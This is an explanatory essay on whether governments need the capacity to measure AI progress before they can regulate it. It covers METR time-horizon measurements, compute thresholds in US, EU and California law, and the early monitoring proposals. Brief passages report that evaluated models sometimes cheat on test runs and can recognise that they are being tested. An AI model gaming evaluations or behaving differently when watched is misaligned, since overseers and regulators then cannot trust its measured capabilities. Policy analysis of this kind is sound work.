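# Government capacity to monitor AI progress as a precondition for regulation that tracks trends

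## What regulation tied to AI trends would have to measure

Trend-tracking regulation tightens or loosens AI developers' legal duties as measured AI capability changes. Most safety law deals with one product at a time, as when a regulator approves a drug or orders the recall of a car. A trend-tracking rule depends on a series of measurements, taken the same way each time by someone with access to the AI systems. Researchers proposed in 2021 that governments build the capacity to take these measurements, and by December 2026 some governments had built part of it.

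In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI) is responsible for this work. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The US equivalent is a testing centre within the standards agency NIST. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then CAISI, and has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026. Outside government, groups such as METR and Epoch AI publish measurements of AI progress over time.

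### Compute and capability

The rules at issue concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Which models qualify changes quickly: *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 as examples from March 2025, and neither would qualify today. A law therefore needs a test for which models it covers, and that test has to be updated as models improve.

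One candidate is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply, and the EU and the US both adopted such thresholds in 2023 and 2024. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes them as simple but imprecise, since they use the size of the training run as a proxy for what the model can do. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), treat them as an initial filter. The proxy also becomes less accurate as training methods improve, because developers need less compute to reach a given ability. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes letting regulators revise the threshold quickly to address this. As *Beyond Training* (2026) points out, a training threshold also doesn't count the computing power a model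 uses when it runs, although more of it can make the same model more capable.

The alternative is a capability threshold, a level of tested ability above which duties apply. It requires an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers already use capability thresholds in their own safety policies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a company that promises stronger security and monitoring if its model proves able to help novices make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Regulators have mostly stayed with compute because it can be checked much as accounts are audited, while checking capability requires getting access to the model and running it.

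### Why a trend and not a release

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known series of capability measurements. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, against 1 hour 50 minutes for the previous best model. OpenAI's o3, released less than four months before GPT-5, had a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes. Growth from o3 to GPT-5 implies a doubling time of about six and a half months, which was roughly the pace of the preceding six years. Still, one reader in a forum thread, tdo's *Shortform* (2025), took GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against a well-known forecast of accelerating progress, and the release fed a wider claim that AI was slowing down.

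The opposite happened in February 2026, when a single release, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the leading horizon from about 5 hours to about 12, only two and a half months after its predecessor. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that the result had "turned the dial from feverish to panicked". In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, raised her own forecasts but did not take the number literally, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The bottom of that range is barely above the previous model's score. Anyone who argued for or against regulation from either release alone was relying on one noisy data point.

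A trend also has advantages in legal design. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, argues that a fixed line encourages developers to arrange their releases around it, and that a rule that visibly relaxes in quiet periods is more likely to survive a change of government. Such a rule would have had little occasion to relax so far, because the measured horizons have kept growing exponentially.

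### The four parts of a rule

A trend-tracking rule needs an indicator, a body that measures it, a trigger, and a duty that follows once the trigger fires. Mehta's proposal has all four, borrowed from Basel III, the bank capital rules that followed the 2008 crisis. Basel III provides for extra capital when credit grows unusually fast relative to GDP. Mehta's indicator, a "Capability Surge Index", chiefly follows the growth of a quantity that he defines for each model as

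C × A × R,

where C is effective training compute, A is a score from 0 to 1 for the model's autonomy, and R is a similar score for how many systems and users it can reach. A government coordinator would watch the index across the most important laboratories. It would have to respond to a surge in public, though it would keep discretion over how far to tighten. The duties include isolating networks, slowing deployment and commissioning audits.

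A simpler, invented law shows the difficulties better. Suppose a legislature requires developers to admit outside testers before every release once their models complete eight-hour tasks half the time. The indicator is the 50% time horizon, the trigger is eight hours, and the duty is outside testing. The legislature has a government agency do the measuring.

**The indicator.** The agency first has to know what "eight hours" refers to. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled people attempt most of the tasks against the clock, the model attempts each one several times, and analysts fit a curve to the model's successes. In the standard version, the probability of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

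p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer and *h* is the horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. This does not mean that the model has an even chance on every task of that length. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The choice of success rate matters enormously too. For Claude Opus 4.6 the 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon a little over one, so a legislature that wrote "four times in five" in place of "half the time" would have passed a very different law.

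The indicator also may not measure what the legislature cares about. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's series with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam concludes that the charts mislead about real work. This is less of a problem for a regulator, because a test can overstate the level and still track change reliably. But a legislature worried about biological weapons would still need a different test.

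Measuring a trend requires repeating the same test. One METR evaluation involves about a thousand runs, a search for runs in which the model cheated, and human review, and it typically takes at least one to two weeks. METR does not promise to cover every model, and in May 2026 it had not published a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. An agency whose figures trigger legal duties could not skip models in this way, because the developer of an unmeasured model would escape those duties.

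The test also becomes less useful as models improve. The tasks behind METR's original series mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and by May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that getting two human timings for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost over a million dollars. The agency would then also have to run older models on the new tasks to tell whether a jump in scores came from greater capability or from the change of test.

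The hypothetical law applies before release, so the agency must have access to models that the public cannot use. Mehta notes that developers often use their most capable versions internally first. Developers currently decide how much an outsider may see and repeat. Anthropic gave METR a high level of access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but kept the right to redact non-public information. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had occurred. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. A government agency working under the same terms might reach a sound finding but be unable to show a court or parliament the evidence for it.

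If regulation is triggered at a time horizon of eight hours, measurement error can decide whether a model is covered. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 11 hours 59 minutes on the full set of tasks and 7 hours 11 minutes on the private tasks alone. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) calls the private-only version a reasonable choice and attributes the gap mostly to a handful of published tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. The model could therefore be covered or exempt depending on which tasks were counted, even if no one had made a mistake. Mistakes can also change the result. In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its statistics, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, enough to move a nine-hour model below the trigger.

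The law would have to specify in advance whether this uncertainty counts for or against the developer. A duty that applies only when the whole confidence interval lies above eight hours would not cover Claude Opus 4.6. If the central estimate were enough, the duty would cover the model, and its developer would have a strong reason to dispute the statistics.

A trigger tied to the rate of progress would rest on firmer figures than one tied to a fixed time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the series, allowing for uncertainty in the human timings. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but one plausible systematic error shifted the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. On a fast trend, an error of that size would mostly affect the date when an eight-hour trigger fires. At the recent doubling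 time of 3.6 months reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the trigger would fire about four months early or late, which may be tolerable for outside testing.

Detecting a change in the rate of progress requires a long data series. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, one benchmark had only about a year of earlier data, which gave little statistical power to find a break. Equal multiples also may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

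Mehta observes that discovering a risk is different from acting on it, and that as of July 2026 the US centre, then called CAISI, had no mandate to enforce anything. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that a statute can create a duty and leave its operation to later rules, and that whether anyone can carry it out depends on mandates and budgets. In the invented case, an official must have the power to order the testing, and qualified testers must be available. If the agency needs a year after the trigger is met to write its testing rules, and horizons double every 3.6 months, the models will by then manage tasks ten times as long.

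The trigger would also need review. Faisal reports that by November 2026 leading models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, so an eight-hour threshold would no longer separate one frontier developer from another. A review clause addresses this by requiring or allowing a threshold to be reconsidered. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that such mechanisms cover the metric as well as the number, since the metric may stop being useful before the number is out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are also getting harder to measure, so the evidence for these reviews would be getting harder to collect as they came due.

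### Whether capacity must come first

All this supports some version of the claim that government capacity to measure AI progress is a precondition for rules that track it. The weak version is only that such rules will work badly without that capacity, while the strong version is that they should wait until it exists.

Bullock (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, comes close to the strong form of the precondition claim. He and Christoph Winter argue that governments should avoid over-regulating in the short term while they build the institutions to regulate very advanced AI competently, should it arrive. According to the institute's summary of its essay *Radical Optionality*, this capacity will take years to build, and society cannot wait for transformative systems before starting. The case for holding back on rules is that a legislature without measurements is likely to choose the wrong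 indicator or threshold, and statutes are slow to amend.

The weak form allows governments to legislate sooner with cruder tools. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary", and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes starting with a compute threshold and using capability tests to adjust it over time. Supporters of either form can agree on funding the testers, but the disagreement over access is harder to resolve. Developers control the unreleased models. If they don't voluntarily grant access on terms a regulator can use, a government that waits for the capacity before making the rule may get neither the capacity nor the rule.

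## The first proposals for government monitoring, 2021 to 2023

The researchers who first proposed that governments track AI progress said little about the problem of access. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark described a monitoring system that would rely mostly on published research and products already for sale. Whittlestone was then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Clark had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and had helped create the AI Index, Stanford's annual collection of data on AI research, investment and policy.

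### The information gap

Whittlestone and Clark argued that governments kept finding out about AI systems after companies had released them. Their examples included facial recognition from firms such as Clearview AI, deepfake video, biased vision and language systems, and recommendation algorithms that radicalised people. Officials mostly learned about AI by convening experts, which Whittlestone and Clark considered too slow and infrequent. They accepted that a panel of experts is sometimes the best source, but argued that officials without continuous data would often not know which subjects needed one.

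They also thought governments could have foreseen much of this. The technologies had been in research and development for well over a decade, and researchers published openly and scored their systems on shared benchmarks. Recent work on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, its data and the computing power used to train it, gave a rough idea of what larger systems could do. Moore's law had already let governments plan for cheaper computing years ahead.

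The paper defines measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty, and monitoring as repeating the measurement over time. Repeated measurements can show that one trend is moving faster than another. For example, if AI tools for cyberattack were developing much faster than tools for defence, a government could put more money into defence. This is close to trend-tracking regulation, except that the government responds with funding instead of a legal duty.

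### What governments would measure

Whittlestone and Clark based their proposal for monitoring AI systems already in use on earlier tests of face recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades project found that systems from IBM, Microsoft and other companies performed differently depending on a person's gender and skin type, and IBM updated its system in response. In 2019 NIST tested more than a hundred systems and produced about 1,200 pages of technical analysis. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run such tests continuously, because developers keep changing their systems after release. Governments could also publish rankings, similar to the Energy Star label for energy efficiency, so that buyers could compare products and companies would compete to improve.

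To monitor new capabilities, governments could count publications, follow benchmark scores and track research inputs such as computing power and dataset size. Inputs might give earlier warning than scores. Some suggested measures combined existing tests. For example, ImageNet, a standard set of photographs for testing image recognition, has harder variants made up of confusing natural images or of cartoons and sculptures. If scores rose faster on the ordinary set than on the harder ones, capability would be growing faster than reliability. Where no good test existed, as in robotics, a government could pay for one. Amazon had run a yearly contest for robots that pick items off shelves, but ended it after 2017, apparently because the company was disappointed with the progress.

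The third concern was AI's effect on society. The paper's proposed pilot projects included a national record of harms from AI, counts of AI systems in use in each sector, and tracking of AI's use for particular tasks to see how jobs might change. Others would identify people whom existing datasets fail to represent, compare countries' research strengths, and estimate how much of the world's talent, data and computing power each actor controlled.

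Whittlestone and Clark gave no budget or headcount. Their cheapest option was to give existing agencies extra money for teams that already did similar work, and their most ambitious was to create a new government department. They worried more that a measurement body would produce figures nobody in government used, so they wanted every pilot to start from a need that a particular policy team had expressed.

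Government would set the objectives and keep the core infrastructure, such as combined datasets and search tools, while universities and companies did specialised work under contract. In-house staff would understand what policymakers needed and could advise other departments. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) later gave private bodies a larger role, dividing the work of regulation itself between government and private regulators. It still warns that relying too heavily on industry for technical standards takes decisions about values away from accountable public bodies.

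### Whether private trackers were enough

An obvious objection to government monitoring is that people outside government were already tracking AI progress. Stanford published the AI Index, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, analysed research publications, so a ministry could read their reports for free.

Whittlestone and Clark replied that such institutions lack a government's access to national data and cannot induce local companies to produce more of it. They added that some might not last, since a project at a think tank or company is less certain to continue than one required by law. They predicted that if governments stayed out, the private sector would fund measurement that served narrow commercial interests.

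Two years later, *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey of existing trackers, gave this reply some support. The institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, found that annual reports went out of date quickly and that the AI Incident Database, which relies on news and user reports, probably favoured high-profile failures. Epoch AI missed unreleased models because it depended on what developers chose to publish. But the survey also found that the dashboards of AI Watch, which the European Commission runs, did not use live data, so public ownership had evidently not solved the problem of speed.

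The argument from access was also weaker than it looked, at least for measuring capability. In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark said that governments would analyse what was commercially available and would not seek more corporate information than an ordinary customer could expect. A civil servant testing a model on those terms would see no more of it than a Stanford researcher. They acknowledged that companies might share confidential information about emerging security threats. The Ada Lovelace Institute had a better answer to the objection, because it proposed using powers that no university has, including the power to require developers by law to disclose information about systems above a certain level of risk.

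### The proposals of 2023

Clark (2023) returned to the subject in *Information Markets and AI Development*, a chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*. He argued that most governments were becoming less able to understand AI just as large-scale deployment began. AI researchers already used benchmarks to regulate themselves informally, and he wanted governments to use the same measures in policymaking, starting with infrastructure for monitoring AI publications. He also warned that benchmarks were becoming irrelevant faster and faster.

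In April 2023, Anthropic wrote in *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023) that the ability to measure AI systems is "both an enabler and a prerequisite to effective regulation". This was an early statement of the claim that government capacity must come before regulation. To build part of that capacity, Anthropic recommended in an accompanying memo (2023) that NIST receive $15 million above its 2023 level and about 22 more AI positions. NIST had already requested about half of those positions.

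By mid-2023, a government could no longer learn what the leading laboratories were doing by monitoring their publications. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March without disclosing its size, training compute, data or training method, citing competition and safety. In June, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic promised the British government early or priority access to their models. That same week, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published Mulani and Whittlestone's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, which argued that early access would not give the government enough foresight.

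Under a proposed voluntary pilot, leading developers would send "training run reports" to the Office for Artificial Intelligence, a small unit within government. The reports would cover only new models that used unusually large amounts of compute or had unusually general abilities. Developers would submit the first version before training, ideally at least a month ahead, and fuller versions during training, before release and afterwards. Each report would list the developer's evaluations and their results, including tests for dangerous abilities such as cyberattack and weapon design. It would also give the training compute in FLOP and the number, type and location of the chips. Officials could use the evaluation results to prepare for a particular model and the compute figures to forecast later models.

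The reports would arrive before a model was finished and would contain facts that no one could learn by using it. They would also include results from evaluations that the government could not yet run itself. Mulani and Whittlestone thought a policy manager and two technical experts could run the pilot. Three people might be enough to read the reports, but hardly enough to check them by repeating the evaluations.

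Mulani and Whittlestone acknowledged two risks in their plan. A leak could help competitors or criminals, so only a few trusted officials would see the full reports. A developer that had to report bad results might stop looking for them, so they suggested assurances about how government would use the information, and possibly protection from liability. They kept the scheme voluntary partly because they feared that compulsion could reduce the amount and quality of what developers shared.

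The Ada Lovelace Institute published its report in July, with support from a government research programme. It too wanted developers to give notice of large training runs, voluntarily at first, but it was more willing to use the law if they did not cooperate. Cloud companies could help by requiring documentation from customers who rent computers for training. The institute also proposed a national repository of AI harms, and statistics on compute drawn from company accounts, import duties, export controls and voluntary disclosures. A central body would deal with the developers of general-purpose models, so that they would not receive overlapping demands from different regulators.

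The report's evidence on cost suggests that a wider programme would need far more than three people. Almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed for a UN-backed study had significantly underestimated the resources needed for sandboxes, controlled trials in which companies test new products under supervision. Judging by existing British schemes, an ombudsman for AI complaints, another option in the report, might cost from the low tens of millions of pounds to about £250 million a year.

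### The comparison with inflation

Whittlestone and Clark pointed out that governments already rely on measures such as inflation and COVID-19 data, and the Ada Lovelace Institute developed the comparison with AI monitoring. To measure inflation, statisticians combine thousands of prices into one estimate, which ministers use to set policy and the public can use to judge those ministers. The comparison supports measuring AI progress regularly and by a common method, with someone other than the AI companies doing the measuring.

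It also supports legal powers to collect data. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop point out in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) that Britain's Office for National Statistics can compel businesses to answer surveys under the Digital Economy Act 2017. They warn that voluntary cooperation may bring selection bias, since some companies will provide far more information than others. GovAI's pilot had this weakness, because a developer with something to hide could decline to join.

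The comparison works less well for capability, because the kind of thing being measured changes. A loaf of bread in 2023 is much the same product as a loaf in 2021, so their prices can be compared. An ImageNet score doesn't measure whether a language model can write malware, and a government that followed only ImageNet would have missed that ability. Price statisticians have a milder version of this problem when products improve. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, list quality change among the things that official statistics will struggle to capture as AI spreads. But a statistician usually knows which product has improved, whereas an AI evaluator may have to invent a test for an ability that nobody had thought to measure.

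AI developers can also train their models to do well on the tests used to evaluate them. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, applies Goodhart's law to this problem. The law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Charles Goodhart was writing about monetary policy, so the problem affects economic statistics too, but a developer has far more influence over its own benchmark score than a single shop has over the inflation rate. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4's training data accidentally included some standard benchmarks, and newer models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested. The essay recommends that every major evaluation framework expire unless someone shows that it still works.

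A single headline figure like the inflation rate would therefore be a poor way to track AI progress. In Stanford HAI's *How Do Governments Track and Understand AI?* (2020), Clark wanted standard units for AI, like horsepower for cars, but warned that one score could hide a face recognition system's failure on a particular group. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) proposes that statistical agencies and independent evaluators jointly estimate AI's capabilities and publish their methods and uncertainty ranges. These estimates would accompany other agencies' figures on markets and jobs. The OECD has developed trial indicators that compare AI with human abilities across several areas.

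Private ownership creates the most serious difficulty. Outsiders can't examine an unreleased model on its developer's servers the way they can look up the price of bread in a shop. Even the developer may not know what the model can do until someone tests it. Powers like those of the Office for National Statistics work well for figures that a company already holds, such as sales or numbers of users. To measure capability, a government must either run the tests itself or trust the developer's results.

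### Reaching models before release

Some of the 2021 predictions soon came true. Whittlestone and Clark had expected that, without monitoring, the knowledge gap between companies and governments would widen and surprises would lead to hurried lawmaking. GPT-4 widened the gap, and Mulani and Whittlestone described the reaction to ChatGPT as "hasty and panicked", although Whittlestone was judging a prediction she had helped make. The 2021 paper was also right to suggest watching large concentrations of compute for early signs of powerful systems.

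Its main mistake was to assume that governments could learn what they needed from products on the market. By 2023 developers were holding models back for safety checks, and Mulani and Whittlestone expected them to wait longer between developing an ability and announcing it. The government would have learned about models much earlier from the reports they proposed, but the evidence would still have come from the developers.

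Clark's company went further that June, when Anthropic (2023) called on the US government to make red teaming mandatory before release, with outside experts trying to make a model misbehave. It wanted good external testers in place before the requirement began, because people with the skills worked almost exclusively in private AI laboratories. Britain founded AISI five months later to do such testing within government. In 2024 Clark welcomed the US institute's plans to test Anthropic's models before wide deployment, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024).

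The 2023 proposals also left open what a government should do with an alarming result. GovAI's team would have passed recommendations to regulators, standards bodies and security advisers, but it would have had no power to delay a release. The Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledged that nobody yet knew how much warning the government would need or how it could respond.

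## Compute thresholds written into law, 2023 to 2024

Governments had barely begun to test AI models when they wrote their first rules for the most capable ones. They identified those models by training compute instead of test results, mainly because a developer can estimate compute before training, while nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities until it has been trained. A company that intends to run thousands of chips for months has to budget for them, so it knows in advance roughly how much compute it will use.

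Compute also suits regulators because chips are physical objects that someone has to buy, house and power, so a large training run is harder to hide than a new algorithm. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concludes that compute is a good input to target wherever rules on the inputs to AI are justified. A study for the European Commission by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), also titled *Training Compute Thresholds* like Heim and Koessler's paper, adds that compute tracks cost, so a threshold falls on the developers with the most money. Compute also tracks ability, within limits. Across 231 language models, those with larger training runs tended to predict the next piece of text better, but compute is a poor guide to how a model will do on any one task.

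### Estimating a model's training compute

For most language models a short formula gives a usable estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments in its training text. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how the parameter should change takes about four more.

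Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released that December, falls below it. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, and the formula needs the smaller number:

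6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The result is a third of the threshold. An official who used all 671 billion parameters in the formula would get about 6 × 10^25 and wrongly conclude that the model exceeds the threshold.

The formula covers only the main phase of training. Developers then train the model further, for example to improve its reasoning, and this later phase has grown. It accounted for about 20% of the compute used for DeepSeek's R1. Erben and colleagues found no standard method for counting compute across different designs and suggested including all computation that directly changes the parameters of the released model. In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published guidelines for developers with an annex on training compute.

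A second way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed in use and the length of the training run. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates, because a large gap between them would give a regulator a reason to investigate.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supply for national defence, to require companies to report to the federal government if they were developing very large models or planned to. They had to describe their training plans and the security around training, state who held the finished model's parameters, and share the results of red-team tests. Companies with large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. The order did not require companies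 to get permission to develop the models or run the clusters.

The reporting duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, presumably out of fear that a small specialised model could help someone make a pathogen. The threshold for computing clusters was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, a cluster at that threshold would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days.

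These numbers applied only until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, which it then had to "update as needed on a regular basis". The order set no timetable for updates and did not specify what evidence should prompt one. However, the reports triggered by the threshold would have given the department evidence of how large new training runs were and what the models could do.

In September 2024 the department proposed a rule for regular reporting that kept the 10^26 figure. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, before the department had made the rule final. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* identifies the revoking order as Executive Order 14148. The revocation ended both the duty to report and the duty to update the threshold.

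### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began a year later. Its formal threshold is based on capability. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that compute threshold or learning that it will, though it may argue that its model is an exception. It must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A training run of this size cost tens of millions of euros, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

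The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time and energy
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and its ability to learn new tasks
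- its reach in the EU market, which the Commission may presume to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

Officials could look up most of these items in company records. The item on benchmarks and autonomy requires someone to have evaluated the model, and officials would probably discover a small model with a dangerous ability only through such an evaluation.

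The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by adopting a delegated act, which amends details of a law without new legislation. The European Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. The power lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the member states oppose the renewal. The Commission is supposed to update the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, but no deadline requires a review.

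Article 112, which sets the Act's review timetable, doesn't supply one either. The Commission must review the banned practices and the list of high-risk uses every year. By August 2028 it must assess whether the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, has enough powers and resources. A report on the whole Act is due by August 2029 and every four years after that. The compute used to train leading models has been growing four- to fivefold a year. If that continued, the largest training runs at the time of the first full report would use 1,000 to 3,000 times as much compute as those five years earlier.

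### California's SB 1047

California came closest to creating a body whose job was to adjust the threshold. SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. It also covered fine-tuned versions of those models if the fine-tuning (further training) took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million. The compute thresholds would have applied until the end of 2026, after which the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset them every year, subject to approval by a new Board of Frontier Models. The board's nine members would have included people from the AI industry and the open-source community, and specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction.

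Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might prove as dangerous. He also said that California should not settle for a law without an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. This second objection was odd because the bill included an annual review, though the first review would have come only after the law had been in force for some time. Newsom turned to outside experts, whose work became the California report by Bommasani and colleagues. The state's next attempt, SB 53, returned to the 10^26 compute threshold, as did New York's RAISE Act.

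### What a revision requires officials to know

An official deciding whether a threshold is still right has to know how many models exceed it, how capable a model trained with a given amount of compute now is, and whether developers are reporting honestly. The Commerce Department would have received much of this information under the executive order. California's agency would have had to work out which models could cause serious harm and how much compute their training had used. The Commission receives notifications from developers of models above 10^25 operations, but has to find out for itself about models just below the threshold and undeclared training runs.

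To find undeclared runs, Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators keep a register of large computing clusters, require cloud companies to identify their biggest customers, and protect whistleblowers. Regulators could also look for models that perform suspiciously well for the compute their developers report. But Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the AI Act gives the Commission authority to obtain cloud companies' data. The American order had gone further by telling the Commerce Department, in addition to requiring the reports on clusters, to propose rules under which US cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models.

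### Criticisms of compute as a measure

Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher then at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known criticism of these laws in a 2024 paper on the limits of compute thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She concluded that fixed thresholds were shortsighted and would probably fail to reduce risk.

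Better algorithms are one reason training compute is an imperfect measure of a model's ability. DeepSeek-V3 came out within six months of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and used less than a tenth of the compute, but DeepSeek reported that it beat the older model on most benchmarks. European law presumed systemic risk for Meta's model and not for DeepSeek's, even though DeepSeek's was the more capable of the two by those results.

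Training thresholds also don't count the compute a model uses when it runs, for example to produce long chains of reasoning or to generate many answers and select the best. Distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, gives the smaller model much of the larger one's ability with far less compute. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, so a company could add a dangerous skill to an existing model while barely changing its total training compute.

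Heim and Koessler reply that compute only has to work as a first filter, after which evaluations determine what the developer must do. On this view, catching a harmless model matters little, because its developer only faces some paperwork and testing. As written, the AI Act follows this pattern, and models that the filter misses can still be designated under Annex XIII.

The reply answers the charge of imprecision well. It is weaker where the filter lets a dangerous model through, because the second route works only if somebody has noticed the model and tested it. A first filter also needs a second stage, which governments had very little capacity to run in 2024. The reply also doesn't address the growth of training runs. If the threshold never moves, it will eventually catch nearly every serious model and stop working as a filter.

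People who agree that the threshold should move may disagree about the direction. Progress in algorithms is a reason to lower it, but a regulator with few staff needs a higher one to keep the number of models manageable. And if society gets better at defending itself, a model that was once alarming may no longer need special rules. Erben and colleagues trace the conflict to an unsettled question about the purpose of the law. If the aim is early warning, the threshold should rise as the largest models grow. If the aim is to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability, it has to fall, and the number of models covered would grow very quickly.

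Erben and colleagues thought compute was best used for early warning, to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They advised the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it twice a year, considering the number of models covered, recent gains in capability and evidence on algorithmic efficiency. The evidence on efficiency is expensive to collect because researchers have to train models with and without a given technique to see how much it contributes. They asked whether the enforcement authorities could pay for such experiments themselves.

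### How many models will cross the line

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed the EU threshold and the 10^26 threshold by 2028. The Biden administration used 10^26 again in January 2025 in the AI Diffusion Framework, an export-control rule that the Trump administration abandoned in May.

Their method starts from the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year. They assumed that 40% of it would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided that training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. When they applied the method to the years 2020 to 2023, every actual count fell within its 90% intervals.

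| Released models | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total by year's end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
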